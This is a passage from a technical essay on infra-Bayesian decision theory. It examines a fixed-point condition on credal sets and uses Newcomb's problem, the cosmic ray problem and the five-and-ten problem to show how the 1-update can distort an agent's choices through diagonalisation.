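To finish (a), we check that D is an infradistribution. It is monotone because raising f never lowers any Θ(π)(f(π, ·)), so it never lowers their minimum. It is concave because a minimum of concave functionals is concave. The uniform Lipschitz bound carries over from Θ to D. The bound must be the same for every policy because, with infinitely many policies, separate bounds could grow without limit. Finally, the normalisation condition sets the minima D(0) and D(1) to 0 and 1.

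For (b), converting Θ back returns D by the equation. Four of the five conditions on Θ hold whether or not D satisfies the equation. For example, Θ has sensible supports because D covers only pairs in which the policy can produce the history, and the values of Θ agree on the maximum because U_π is the constant 1 whenever U is. The fifth condition, normalisation, depends on the equation. The lowest value of Θ(π)(0) over all policies is R(D)(0), and the equation guarantees that this equals D(0), which is 0.

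The proof of (a) does not require Θ to be true. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the opaque box will be empty whatever it does. Its Θ gives one-boxing a value of 0 and two-boxing a value of 0.1. The corresponding D is the credal set generated by "one box, empty" and "both boxes, empty", and it satisfies the equation, as the correct description does. The equation can therefore show that a description contains some set of answers to "what would happen if I adopted π?", but not that the answers are right.

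### Limits of policies

Lower semicontinuity is the hardest condition to prove. It matters only when there are infinitely many policies, as there are for an agent with an infinite future. A sequence of policies approaches π if, for every *k*, all the policies from some point in the sequence onward agree with π for the first *k* days. For example, "decline until day *n*, then accept every day" approaches "always decline" as *n* grows.

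A predictor can make lower-semicontinuity fail at such a limit. Suppose the agent may accept or decline an offer each day, and learns after its first decision whether it has won a prize worth 1. The predictor awards the prize only to an agent whose policy is to decline forever. A policy that declines until day *n* and accepts from then on is worth 0, but as *n* grows these policies approach the policy of always declining, which is worth 1, so this Θ is not lower-semicontinuous. If we convert it to D anyway, the credal set behind D includes, for every *n*, a world in which the agent declines until day *n* and wins nothing. A credal set is closed, so it must also include the limit of these worlds, in which the agent always declines and wins nothing. This extra world remains when we update D on "always decline", so the worst case is 0 instead of 1.

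The theory allows a predictor that withholds the prize only from an agent that always declines, even though that predictor would have to check infinitely many days. The need for infinite checking therefore doesn't justify excluding the other predictor. With the allowed predictor, the accepting policies are worth 1 and their limit is worth 0, which lower semicontinuity permits. The theory treats the two predictors differently because of its worst-case rule, under which an extra bad world changes a policy's value but an extra good one does not.

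For (b), Appel had to prove that the Θ extracted from any D is lower-semicontinuous. Let π₁, π₂, … be policies that approach π. The value of the *n*th policy is D applied to a function that equals U on that policy and 1 elsewhere. The natural step of taking the limit of these functions as *n* grows fails because the limit can lose the utility of π. If none of the policies is π itself, every function equals 1 at pairs with policy π. At pairs with any other policy, only finitely many of the functions are below 1, so their limit is the constant 1.

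Appel's remedy was to group the policies. Let gₙ equal U on π and on every policy in the sequence from the *n*th onward, and equal 1 elsewhere. These functions increase with *n*, because each equals 1 on more pairs than the one before, and they approach U_π, the function we need. Each gₙ also lies at or below the function for the *n*th policy, so by monotonicity its value under D is a lower bound on the value of that policy.

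It remains to show that the values of these functions under D approach the value of U_π. The functions jump to 1 outside a closed set, but they are lower-semicontinuous, and any bounded lower-semicontinuous function here can be approximated by an increasing sequence of continuous ones. Appel merges these approximations into a single sequence, whose *n*th member is the pointwise maximum of the *n*th approximations to g₁, …, gₙ. The members are continuous and increasing, the *n*th never exceeds gₙ, and the sequence approaches U_π. The values of such a sequence under D approach the value of its limit, as in the monotone convergence theorem for ordinary integrals. So the values of the policies cannot converge to anything below Θ(π)(U).

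Most of the tools for this came from work on extending infradistributions to functions with jumps. Appel, posting as Diffractor (2021), had shown in *Infra-Domain proofs 1* that the limit of an increasing sequence of lower-semicontinuous functions is also lower-semicontinuous, provided the functions have lower bounds. An older proof, in *lbit proofs 3 propositions 19 22*, covered the semidirect product only when the descriptions K(x) vary continuously with x, which would have been too narrow for the theorem. If D is certain of a single policy, the extracted Θ gives that policy its real value and every other policy, however similar, a value of 1. The value therefore jumps down at that policy, which lower semicontinuity allows.

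### The step-by-step formats

The full theorem also covers the step-by-step versions of D and Θ. Appel arranges the four formats in a square, with a translation in each direction along every side. By the theorem, all routes from one corner to another give the same result. The written proof shows first that each of the eight translations preserves the required properties, then that going along a side and back changes nothing, and finally that two different routes between opposite corners agree.

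The step-by-step formats add little to the argument because each state already contains the whole history that will unfold, along with a policy. In the third-person version, each step reads the next action and observation from the stored history and removes them from it. In the first-person version, the agent supplies an action. If it matches the next action in the stored history, the agent receives the stored observation. Otherwise the result is ⊥, because the state rules out that action.

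These two rules convert into each other as D and Θ do. A 1-update of the third-person step on a given action returns the stored observation if the action matches and ⊥ if it doesn't. In the other direction, total uncertainty over actions takes the minimum over all of them, and every action except the matching one has value 1, so it doesn't affect the minimum. Running either version forward forever reproduces the stored history. An infinite chain of steps doesn't always have a well-defined value, since small errors could grow at each step, but here every step returns either a certainty or ⊥, and neither magnifies differences between utility functions.

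To recover Θ(π) from the step-by-step version, the agent must update the starting state on "my policy is π" as well as supply the actions that π prescribes. Without that update, if it rained on the first day, a world stored with "carry on the first day, and on the second only if it rained" would not be ruled out when the agent asked about "always carry", because the actions would match. But a predictor may have arranged that world for the policy it was stored with. The dependence on the whole policy therefore enters at the start, before the agent acts, and the steps involve only actions. Other versions of the theorem use states that omit the policy.

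### Repairing a description that fails

A description that fails the equation becomes a solution after a single round trip, apart from a possible rescaling. This follows from the definitions. R(D) is ⊤ ⋉ Θ, where Θ is the first-person description extracted from D. The argument that Θ comes back unchanged relied only on every Θ(π) giving the constant 1 a value of 1, and this holds here because D(1) = 1. Extracting a first-person description from R(D) therefore gives the same Θ as before, and building a third-person description from it gives R(D) again. So

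R(R(D)) = R(D).

The repair changes D but not what the agent concludes about any policy. With the 50–50 description of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth 0.9 and two-boxing 0.55 before and after the repair.

R(D) may still not be an infradistribution, because its value *c* for the constant utility 0 may be above 0. If D is a credal set, then *c* is 1 minus the highest probability that any distribution in D gives to any single policy. If at least one distribution in D gives a policy probability 1, then *c* is 0 and no rescaling is necessary. In the 50–50 case the highest probability is one half, so *c* is 0.5.

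Subtracting *c* from every value and dividing by 1 − *c* normalises R(D). This keeps the ranking of policies, and the result still satisfies the equation because the minimum over policies of the rescaled values is the rescaled minimum. Every policy gets the same shift and scale, unlike when each update is rescaled separately, which can make a description that was already a fixed point stop being one.

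The table below compares the passing set with two single distributions over the same two worlds. The last two columns give the policies' values after the repair and any rescaling.

| Description | D(f) | R(D)(f) | *c* | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set generated by both certainties | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 50% one box, 50% both | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 70% one box, 30% both | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.61 |

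For the 50–50 distribution, the repair recovers the credal set exactly because the weights are equal. The 1-update added the same guaranteed utility of 0.5 to both policies, and the rescaling removed it from both. With weights of 70% and 30%, the 1-update adds 0.3 to one-boxing and 0.7 to two-boxing, and the rescaling can't remove both amounts because it shifts both policies equally. The repaired description satisfies the equation and is a proper infradistribution, but it assigns two-boxing a value of 0.61 when the agent would get 0.1.

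The distortion can remain even when no rescaling is necessary. One example is the credal set generated by certainty of "one box, full" and the 50–50 distribution. Here *c* is 0 because the set contains a distribution that gives one-boxing probability 1. The value of two-boxing is 0.45 at first, and one round trip raises it to 0.55. The repaired description is the lower of f₁ and 0.5f₂ + 0.5, and a further round trip leaves the value at 0.55.

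Rescaling is sometimes impossible. If D is a single distribution over infinitely many policies and gives each one probability zero, every update gives ⊥, and so does the round trip. Formally ⊥ satisfies the equation, since it gives every function the value 1, but *c* is then 1 and normalising would divide by zero. In the version with infinite utility, ⊥ arises under much weaker conditions. Even the 50–50 description of Newcomb's problem becomes ⊥ after one round trip, because it gives neither policy probability 1.

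## What the condition guarantees about predicting one's own choice

Appel described a D that satisfies the equation as a system of counterfactuals that makes "no effort at predicting what you do". This looks right in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a bystander prices bets by their worst-case expectation over the credal set generated by "one box, full" and "both boxes, empty". The bystander would pay nothing for a bet that returns $100 if the agent takes one box, and nothing for a bet that returns $100 if the agent takes both. The bystander would pay $100 for the two bets together, because together they always return $100.

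Appel's remark, though, could mean that D gives no policy a probability strictly between 0 and 1, that D rules no policy out, or that the agent cannot know what it will choose even after working out which policy is best. For credal sets, the equation excludes intermediate probabilities, but it allows D to rule policies out and implies nothing about what an agent can know after deliberating.

### Which credal sets satisfy the equation

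Suppose there are finitely many policies. A distribution is certain of a policy if it gives that policy probability 1, even if no single history has probability 1. The *closed convex hull* of a collection of distributions is the smallest credal set that contains them. It consists of all their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures. The next result follows from the definitions.

**Proposition 3.** A credal set D over finitely many policies satisfies the fixed-point equation if and only if D is the closed convex hull of distributions that each assign probability 1 to a single policy.

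*Proof that such a hull satisfies the equation.* A mixture never has a lower expectation than its worst component, so the distributions that generate D determine every worst case. Updating on π keeps the value of f under each generator that is certain of π and replaces it with 1 under all the others. The minimum over all policies therefore includes each generator's original value once and equals D(f).

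*Proof that nothing else does.* Suppose D satisfies the equation, and let f be a utility function whose highest value is 1 − δ, with δ above zero. Let π be the policy with the lowest updated value, and let μ be a distribution in D that gives f_π this value. Outside π, f_π is 1 and f is at most 1 − δ, so

μ(f_π) ≥ μ(f) + δ × μ(the policy is not π) ≥ D(f) + δ × μ(the policy is not π).

The equation gives μ(f_π) = D(f), so the last term must be zero. Therefore μ is certain of π, and μ is the worst case for f.

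Let C be the closed convex hull of those members of D that assign probability 1 to a single policy. C lies inside D, and the two have the same worst-case expectation for every utility function f that stays below 1. They also agree on utility functions that reach 1, because halving such a function brings it below 1 and halves every expectation. If D contained a distribution outside C, then by the separating hyperplane theorem some utility function would have a lower expectation under that distribution than under any member of C. The worst cases of C and D would then differ for that function, which is a contradiction, so D = C.

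The version with infinite utility gives the same result in one step. Updating on π discards every distribution that doesn't assign π probability 1, so the round trip returns the worst case over the distributions that remain.

The distributions that are certain of π can also naturally be read as the counterfactual for π. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that to form the counterfactual in which a program outputs zero, we keep only the members of the convex set that give the other output probability zero. If we form counterfactuals for policies in the same way, then by Proposition 3, D satisfies the equation exactly when it is the set of all mixtures of distributions from its counterfactuals. So for credal sets, Appel was right that D must look like a system of counterfactuals, provided that such a system may lack counterfactuals for some policies.

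The result extends to agents with an infinite future. With infinitely many policies, there may be no policy with the lowest updated value, but some policies have updated values arbitrarily close to D(f). The inequality in the proof implies that the corresponding distributions give all other policies a total weight that shrinks to zero. Policies form a compact space and D is closed, so some sequence of these distributions converges to a member of D that assigns probability 1 to a single policy.

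### No intermediate probabilities

The highest probability that a D of this kind gives to a policy is 1 if some generator is certain of that policy and 0 if none is. The lowest is 0 unless every generator is certain of the policy, in which case it is 1. So the probability of a policy is either exactly 0, exactly 1, or anything from 0 to 1. D cannot assign one-boxing a probability of 0.7, or even restrict it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In Newcomb's problem, the passing set contains the 70–30 distribution along with every other mixture of the two certainties, and removing that distribution alone would change no worst case.

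For an ordinary Bayesian, D is a single distribution, and it satisfies the equation only if it assigns probability 1 to a single policy. A Bayesian description can therefore pass the test only if it predicts the agent's policy completely, which is the opposite of what Appel's remark suggests.

The restriction applies to policies, but actions can still have probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose the chance of rain on the first day is 0.3, and a distribution assigns probability 1 to the policy "leave the umbrella on the first day, and carry it on the second only if it rained". The distribution then gives a probability of 0.3 that the agent carries an umbrella on the second day, because that is the chance of rain on the first. Similarly, D can assign a probability of one half to an action that the agent bases on a coin toss.

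Whether D passes can depend on whether we count an agent's slips as part of its policy. Suppose the predictor foresees what the agent intends, but the agent's hand slips one time in a thousand and it takes the other action. We could generate D from two distributions. One gives 0.999 to "one box, full" and 0.001 to "both boxes, full", and the other gives 0.999 to "both boxes, empty" and 0.001 to "one box, empty". Neither distribution is certain of a policy, so D fails. With the earlier utilities, the round trip raises D(f) from 0.0999 to 0.1009. But if we describe the agent's action as reaching for a box, and the slip as something it then observes, each distribution is certain of one policy and D passes. The agent's prospects are the same under both descriptions, so a small failure of the equation need not mean that the description is poor.

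The equation can fail even when the probabilities of all the policies are unconstrained. For example, we can start with the two certainties, "one box, full" and "both boxes, empty", and add a distribution that gives one half each to "one box, empty" and "both boxes, full". The probability of one-boxing still ranges from 0 to 1. If the utility f is 0 when the predictor errs and 0.9 when it doesn't, D(f) is 0 because of the added distribution. But updating on either policy gives 0.5, so the round trip returns 0.5. The added distribution allows an error only together with a 50–50 forecast of the agent's choice, and the equation rules out that combination. We could instead keep the possibility of error by adding "one box, empty" and "both boxes, full" as separate certainties.

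### Prediction by exclusion

Let D consist of a single distribution that gives probability 1 to "both boxes, empty", and therefore to one policy, so D satisfies the equation. D(f) is f₂, the utility of that one world. Updating on two-boxing gives f₂ and updating on one-boxing gives 1, and the lower of these is f₂, which equals D(f). Yet a bystander who relied on D to predict the agent's choice would be certain of two-boxing and would pay the full $100 for a bet on it.

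The prediction works by ruling out choices. D has no distribution under which the agent takes one box, so one-boxing maps to ⊥ and has a value of 1.

The conditions on Θ allow D to exclude any policies as long as at least one remains. The umbrella-carrying agent with a two-day life has eight policies, so there are 255 possible sets of remaining policies, and 254 of them exclude at least one policy. For example, D could exclude the four policies under which the agent carries the umbrella on the first day. D would then predict that the agent leaves home without an umbrella that day, but would make no prediction about what the agent does on the second day after rain or after sun. D contains every distribution over the remaining policies, so Appel's remark holds for those policies.

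This possibility is easy to miss in the equation D = ⊤ ⋉ Θ, because ⊤ is total uncertainty over all policies. But combining ⊤ with Θ means taking a minimum over policies, and a policy that Θ maps to ⊥ always has value 1, so it drops out of that minimum. D therefore leaves open only the policies that Θ doesn't map to ⊥.

When an agent has an infinite future, D cannot exclude just any set of policies. If D contains distributions that are certain of policies approaching π, it also contains a limit of those distributions, which is certain of π. So D cannot exclude "always decline" while leaving open all the policies that decline for a long time and then accept, although it can exclude every policy that accepts an offer before day ten.

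### The extra clause

To prevent prediction by exclusion, we can add a clause to the equation:

*For every policy, D contains a distribution that is certain of it.*

If the equation holds, a weaker requirement has the same effect. Every policy only needs a positive probability under some distribution in D, because the highest probability of a policy can only be 0 or 1. Appel's practical advice comes close to this requirement. He recommended descriptions in which every policy has a high probability under some member of the set, to keep policies that are unlikely under the description from dominating choices. His theorem does not require this, so it also covers descriptions that exclude policies.

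Updating a credal set on π gives the constant utility 0 a value of 1 minus the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives π. The clause is therefore equivalent to Θ(π)(0) = 0 for every π, whereas normalisation requires only that the lowest of these values be 0.

This form is useful because Proposition 3 covers only credal sets, and other infradistributions can satisfy the equation while making graded predictions that favour one policy. The repaired version of the 70–30 description is an example. After one round trip and rescaling, it assigns f the lower of f₁ and (3f₂ + 4)/7. It satisfies the equation, but under it the value of a $100 bet on one-boxing is about $57 (4/7 of $100), while the same bet on two-boxing is worth nothing. It also keeps the original odds, because the coefficients of f₁ and f₂, 1 and 3/7, are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3.

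The second form of the clause rules this out, because here the constant 0 has a value of 4/7 under two-boxing. When there are at least two policies, the clause makes every all-or-nothing bet on a single policy worthless, because such a bet pays 0 if the agent adopts any other policy, and a payoff of 0 has a value of 0 under each of those policies.

The table compares five descriptions of Newcomb's problem. The prices are for a bet that returns $100 if the agent makes the choice named.

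| Description | Satisfies the equation | Meets the extra clause | Price of one-boxing bet | Price of two-boxing bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by both certainties | Yes | Yes | $0 | $0 |
| Certain of "both boxes, empty" | Yes | No | $0 | $100 |
| 70% one box, 30% both | No | No | $70 | $30 |
| The same, repaired and rescaled | Yes | No | $57 | $0 |
| Both certainties, plus the 50–50 distribution in which the predictor errs | No | Yes | $0 | $0 |

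The last row shows that the clause can't replace the equation. For every policy, some distribution assigns it probability 1, but the added distribution still ties a policy's consequences to a forecast that the agent will adopt it.

### Whether the agent can know what it will choose

Suppose an agent uses the description in the first row, which satisfies the equation and the clause. It calculates that one-boxing is worth 0.8 and two-boxing 0.1. If it also knows that it always adopts the policy with the highest value, it can conclude that it will take one box. D still contains distributions that assign probability 1 to two-boxing. This doesn't contradict the agent's conclusion, because that conclusion depends on its decision rule and on how the two values compare, and D includes neither.

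The agent could add its conclusion to D by discarding every distribution except the one that is certain of "one box, full". The equation would still hold, but the clause would not. Two-boxing would then have a value of 1, so an agent that chose again using the new D would reverse its decision. The agent therefore has a reason to keep D unchanged while deliberating, but it can know what it has decided without adding that knowledge to D.

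The two arguments against self-prediction that Kosoy gave on AXRP, about an agent's size and its ability to defy a forecast, don't prevent the one-boxer from predicting its own choice. It doesn't need a complete model of itself to see that 0.8 is more than 0.1, and nothing in its decision rule makes it defy the result.

A later theory seems to allow such knowledge. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses cover the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own program. To compare policies, they first treat the agent's source code and its policy as independent, then point out that the code in fact determines the policy. They expect that an agent could obtain its own code by quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own text, and then search by brute force for a policy that scores well enough. After the search, an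 agent that reliably follows the result can know its policy.

Someone who holds that an agent can never predict its own choice therefore needs an argument from outside this mathematics. One philosophical tradition going back to Kant assigns prediction and decision to separate standpoints that an agent cannot properly combine. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) challenges that separation with cases in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Similarly, the one-boxer expects to take one box because it has found that one-boxing is better.

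## What happens when a description predicts the agent

An agent that deduces it will take one box can leave that conclusion out of D. If D instead contains a forecast of the agent's policy, as an ordinary Bayesian description would, it fails the fixed-point equation unless the forecast assigns probability 1 to one policy. The 1-update also scores a policy higher the less likely it is, because it counts every world with a different policy as utility 1.

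Let D be a single distribution μ. When the agent updates on a policy π, the worlds in which it has that policy contribute μ(π) × E[U|π], where E[U|π] is the expected utility given π. All other worlds together contribute 1 − μ(π). Adding the two gives

value of π = 1 − μ(π)(1 − E[U|π]).

The term in brackets is the policy's shortfall from the maximum utility. An agent that maximises this value picks the policy with the smallest product of probability and shortfall, so a policy that is half as likely as another can have almost twice the shortfall and still be chosen. If μ gives every policy the same probability, the ranking is correct, because the same factor multiplies every shortfall. Otherwise the forecast distorts the ranking. The umbrella-carrying agent has so many policies over ten days that nearly all of them have tiny probabilities. Their values lie close to 1, and the ratios between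 those probabilities can easily affect the ranking more than what the policies achieve.

Choosing a policy because one's own description gives it a low probability is a form of *diagonalisation*. The name comes from Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which constructs a sequence that differs from every sequence on a given list.

In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that μ gives to one-boxing, and let the predictor be perfect. One-boxing has a shortfall of 0.2 and two-boxing a shortfall of 0.9, so their values are 1 − 0.2*p* and 1 − 0.9(1 − *p*). The agent one-boxes only when 0.2*p* < 0.9(1 − *p*), so *p* must be below 9/11, or about 0.82. If it considers itself 90% likely to one-box, one-boxing is worth 0.82 and two-boxing 0.91, so it takes both boxes and gets 0.1. Ordinary conditioning does better because it values one-boxing at 0.8 and two-boxing at 0.1 for every *p* strictly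 between 0 and 1, so the agent one-boxes.

### The scale of utility

The threshold of 9/11 depends on how we scale the utilities. If we halve them all, one-boxing is worth 0.4 and two-boxing 0.05, the shortfalls become 0.6 and 0.95, and the threshold falls to 0.95/1.55, or about 0.61. An agent that gives itself a 70% chance of one-boxing now takes both boxes, although with the original utilities it would have taken one. If we keep shrinking the utilities, both shortfalls approach 1 and the threshold approaches one half, so the agent ends up doing whatever it considers less likely.

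This objection is serious because utilities are supposed to have no natural unit. In ordinary expected utility theory, multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes no decision. One might reply that the number 1 has a meaning here because it is the value of a contradiction, so halving the utilities of outcomes but not of contradictions changes the problem. But suppose the agent learns that outcomes twice as good as any it had considered are possible somewhere in the universe. To fit them onto a scale from 0 to 1, it must halve the utilities of all other outcomes. There seems to be no reason why this discovery should affect how many boxes it takes.

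For credal sets, the dependence disappears if D satisfies the equation and also contains, for every policy, a distribution certain of that policy. By Proposition 3, distributions certain of a single policy then determine every worst case, so the value of π is the lowest expected utility among the distributions certain of π. Halving the utilities halves all these values, and adding a constant shifts them all equally, so the ranking stays the same.

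The equation alone doesn't achieve this. The repaired and rescaled forecast of 70% for one-boxing satisfies the equation but not the clause. It gives f the lower of f₁ and (3f₂ + 4)/7. The resulting values are 0.8 for one-boxing and 0.61 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. Halving the utilities changes these values to 0.4 and 0.59, so the agent takes both boxes.

### The cosmic ray problem

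An agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.5. Occasionally a cosmic ray strikes its hardware, reverses its action and corrupts its later decisions, reducing its utility to 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left. It goes right in the remaining 0.1% of cases, always because of a ray. How should it decide?

Under evidential decision theory, the agent compares the expected utility given each action. Going left has an expected utility of 0.4, and going right has 0 because the agent turns right only when a ray has struck. The agent therefore goes left, as it expected, so experience never corrects its forecast. If it had started out 99.9% sure of going right, with a ray as the only cause of a left turn, the expected utility would have been 0.5 for going right and 0 for going left. It would then have gone right, and its forecast would have been just as accurate.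 Evidential decision theory gives the agent no way to choose between these two self-fulfilling forecasts, even though the second leads to a better result.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version, in which the agent takes its best action only if a cosmic ray hits it. Given that it takes this action, the agent would pay a significant sum to be reset, because the action is evidence that something has compromised it. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the difficulty to "spurious correlations". The conditional distribution reflects whatever could cause the agent to act that way, which may have nothing to do with what would happen if the agent chose the action.

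*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* nevertheless defends the conditionals. It argues that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, by offering bets that the agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. In the cosmic ray problem, a bet large enough to make the agent go right gives it an ordinary reason to do so, and a right turn is then no longer evidence of a ray. The bookmaker must therefore keep the bets small enough to leave the decision unchanged. The argument also assumes that every action has a positive probability.

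### Four encodings

Appel encoded the problem in three ways to show how the 1-update handles it. The simplest encoding is the agent's own forecast, a single distribution with 0.999 on "left, no ray" and 0.001 on "right, ray". By the formula above, going left is worth 1 − 0.999 × 0.6 = 0.4006 and going right is worth 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999, so the agent goes right.

So the forecast is no longer self-fulfilling, but the agent goes against it for a bad reason. The distribution doesn't include the fact that going right is normally worth 0.5, because a ray causes the only right turn in it. The agent would go right just as readily if every right turn were a disaster. Appel gives the example of an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it is confident that it won't. If launching has a probability of 0.001 and a utility of 0, its updated value is 0.999, and the agent launches unless the utility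 of not launching is at least about 0.999.

It is also hard to adjust the forecast to fit this behaviour. If cosmic rays still cause all the right turns in the forecast, going right remains the better option until its forecast probability reaches 0.375, where both actions are worth 0.625. The agent would therefore keep defying its forecast unless cosmic rays were fairly common.

Appel's remedy is to replace the single distribution with the credal set generated by certainty of "left, no ray" and certainty of "right, ray". Updating on going left gives values of 0.4 and 1 under the two certainties, and updating on going right gives 1 and 0. The worst cases are 0.4 for left and 0 for right, so the agent goes left. This is the correct choice if going right causes the ray.

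Usually, though, we imagine that a ray is equally unlikely whatever the agent intends. Appel's remaining encoding therefore has one distribution for each intention. If the agent intends to go left, it has a 0.999 chance of "left, no ray" and a 0.001 chance of "right, ray". If it intends to go right, the chances are 0.999 for "right, no ray" and 0.001 for "left, ray". This puts the two earlier self-fulfilling forecasts in a single set. Going left is worth the lower of 0.4006 and 0.999. Going right is worth the lower of 0.999 and 0.5005 (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001), so the agent goes right.

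This set fails the fixed-point equation, because neither distribution assigns probability 1 to an action. As with the slipping hand in Newcomb's problem, we can fix this by treating the intention as the agent's policy and the reversal as something it observes afterwards. Each distribution then assigns probability 1 to one policy, and D satisfies both the equation and the extra clause. Each intention is worth its expected utility, which is 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.3996 for going left and 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995 for going right.

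| Description | Left | Right | Satisfies the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, 99.9% left | 0.4006 | 0.999 | No |
| Two certainties, with a ray on the right | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Two intentions, update on the action | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | No |
| Two intentions, update on the intention | 0.3996 | 0.4995 | Yes |

The last two rows differ by only 0.001, but the gap grows with the risk of a reversal. Suppose a ray strikes 30% of the time when the agent intends to go right and 0.1% of the time when it intends to go left. Intending to go right is then worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, which is less than 0.3996, so the agent should intend to go left. If it updates on the action instead, it counts the worlds in which a ray turns it left as utility 1, even though those worlds are what make intending to go right a bad choice. Going right is then worth 0.35 + 0.3, or 0.65, so the agent goes right.

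Appel concluded that the update dissolves the cosmic ray problem. This seems right in that an agent with a suitable credal set is no longer trapped by its own forecast. But the set generated by the two certainties and the set generated by the two intentions both contain the original forecast, "99.9% left", and they lead to opposite actions. They differ on whether going right would bring on a ray. The agent's record of almost always going left can't settle this, so whoever specifies the set must already know the answer.

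### How other distributions restrain the incentive

An agent with a credal set values each policy by its worst case, so a single distribution that gives a policy high probability is enough to remove that policy's bonus for being unlikely. Suppose we add to the nuclear example a distribution in which a launch has probability 1 and utility 0. The value of launching drops from 0.999 to 0, and the agent doesn't launch.

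A distribution that gives a policy a fairly low probability can still determine its value if the outcome is bad enough. Appel considers a set with one distribution that gives π a probability of 1 and a utility of 0.8, and another that gives π a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 0.1. The updated values are 0.8 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, and the agent values π at the lower of the two. With these utilities, the second distribution sets the value whenever it gives π a probability above 2/9, because its expected shortfall from 1 then exceeds 0.2.

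This caution seems reasonable, but it brings back the dependence on scale. Suppose the set also contains a distribution that is certain of a rival policy worth 0.75, and the pessimistic distribution gives its other 0.7 of probability to the rival at the same utility. The set now meets the extra clause for both policies, and the rival wins by 0.75 to 0.73. If we halve the utilities, the pessimistic distribution gives π a value of 0.715, so the other distribution becomes the worst case and gives π 0.4. The rival is worth only 0.375, so π wins. So neither the clause nor the equation can remove the dependence on scale alone.

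An agent with several hypotheses, each an infradistribution, can also combine them by giving each a prior weight. The expectation under the mixture is the weighted average of the expectations under the hypotheses, so the updated value of a policy is the weighted average of its updated values under each hypothesis. In an example of Appel's, a hypothesis with weight 0.1 rules π out, while a hypothesis with weight 0.9 contains a distribution that assigns probability 1 to π and to a terrible result. If that result has utility 0, π is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1, and any policy that the agent expects to do better than 0.1 will beat it. With the weights reversed, π would be worth 0.9, so the prior protects the agent only to the extent that it favours hypotheses that do not rule π out.

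A mixture of descriptions that each satisfy the fixed-point equation may not satisfy it. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to the correct description of Newcomb's problem and 0.1 to one in which the opaque box is always empty. Each description is a credal set that satisfies the equation. Their mixture contains a distribution with 0.9 on "one box, full" and 0.1 on "both boxes, empty". We can't build this distribution from members of the mixture that are certain of a policy, because those certain of one-boxing give "one box, full" at most 0.9, so the mixture fails the equation by Proposition 3.

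Yet the failure does no harm, because the resulting values are the ones a sensible agent would want. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 under both hypotheses. These values scale correctly when we halve the utilities, because neither hypothesis excludes a policy or adds a bonus. The equation is therefore stricter than an agent needs to choose well. An agent that wants D to satisfy it anyway can average the first-person descriptions with the same weights and translate the result.

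The incentive is not limited in this way in the version with infinite utility, where a policy has infinite value unless some distribution in D gives it probability 1. In the cosmic ray problem, both actions have infinite value under the single forecast, and also under the set of two intentions if the agent updates on its action. The agent then cannot rank them. The two encodings that satisfy the equation keep their finite values and give the same answers as before.

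A prior over hypotheses makes the problem worse. If a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million excludes π, the weighted average for π is infinite whatever the other hypotheses imply, so the agent adopts π even if it is nearly certain that π leads to disaster. Appel calls this form of diagonalisation exceptionally aggressive and advises against it. Under the 1-update, the same hypothesis adds at most one millionth to the value of π.

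### Agents that reason by proof

Diagonalisation appeared before infra-Bayesianism, in work on agents that decide by proving theorems about themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the *five-and-ten problem* to illustrate how counterfactuals can go wrong for such agents. An agent that cares only about money may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. But suppose it first finds a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and therefore takes the $5. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so the agent makes the statement true by taking the $5. An agent that searches for proofs in the wrong way can find such a proof because of Löb's theorem, a theorem about self-reference.

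Modal decision theory, named after the modal logic of provability, avoids this trap. The agent begins with the best possible outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it moves to the next-best outcome, and so on. Suppose the agent could prove that it will not take some action. Taking the action would contradict that proof, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove that taking it leads to the best outcome. It would then take the action, unless it had already found another that provably leads to the same outcome.

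The same reasoning gives excluded policies the value 1 in the bounded infra-Bayesian theory, and Appel regards modal decision theory as a special case of the framework.

The two theories differ in how often the agent acts on that value. If the modal agent would respond to a proof by doing the opposite, a sound proof system can't contain the proof, because the theorem would be false, so the agent never has to do the opposite. But a distribution can assign probability 0.001 to going right, and the infra-Bayesian agent with that distribution does go right. The infra-Bayesian agent also responds to forecasts that are far from certain, as its threshold of 9/11 in Newcomb's problem shows, whereas the modal agent responds only to proofs.

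### Exploration

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what a given program will output. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. An agent can use a logical inductor to estimate its own utility given each possible action. But these estimates are unreliable for actions the agent never takes, and the five-and-ten problem shows why.

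Suppose one trader holds most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes the market price and takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the bet is void and the trader loses nothing. The trader can make the same bet every time, and the agent will keep taking the $5. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* reports the same weakness in conditional estimates, which can be nonsensical for an action the agent almost certainly does not take.

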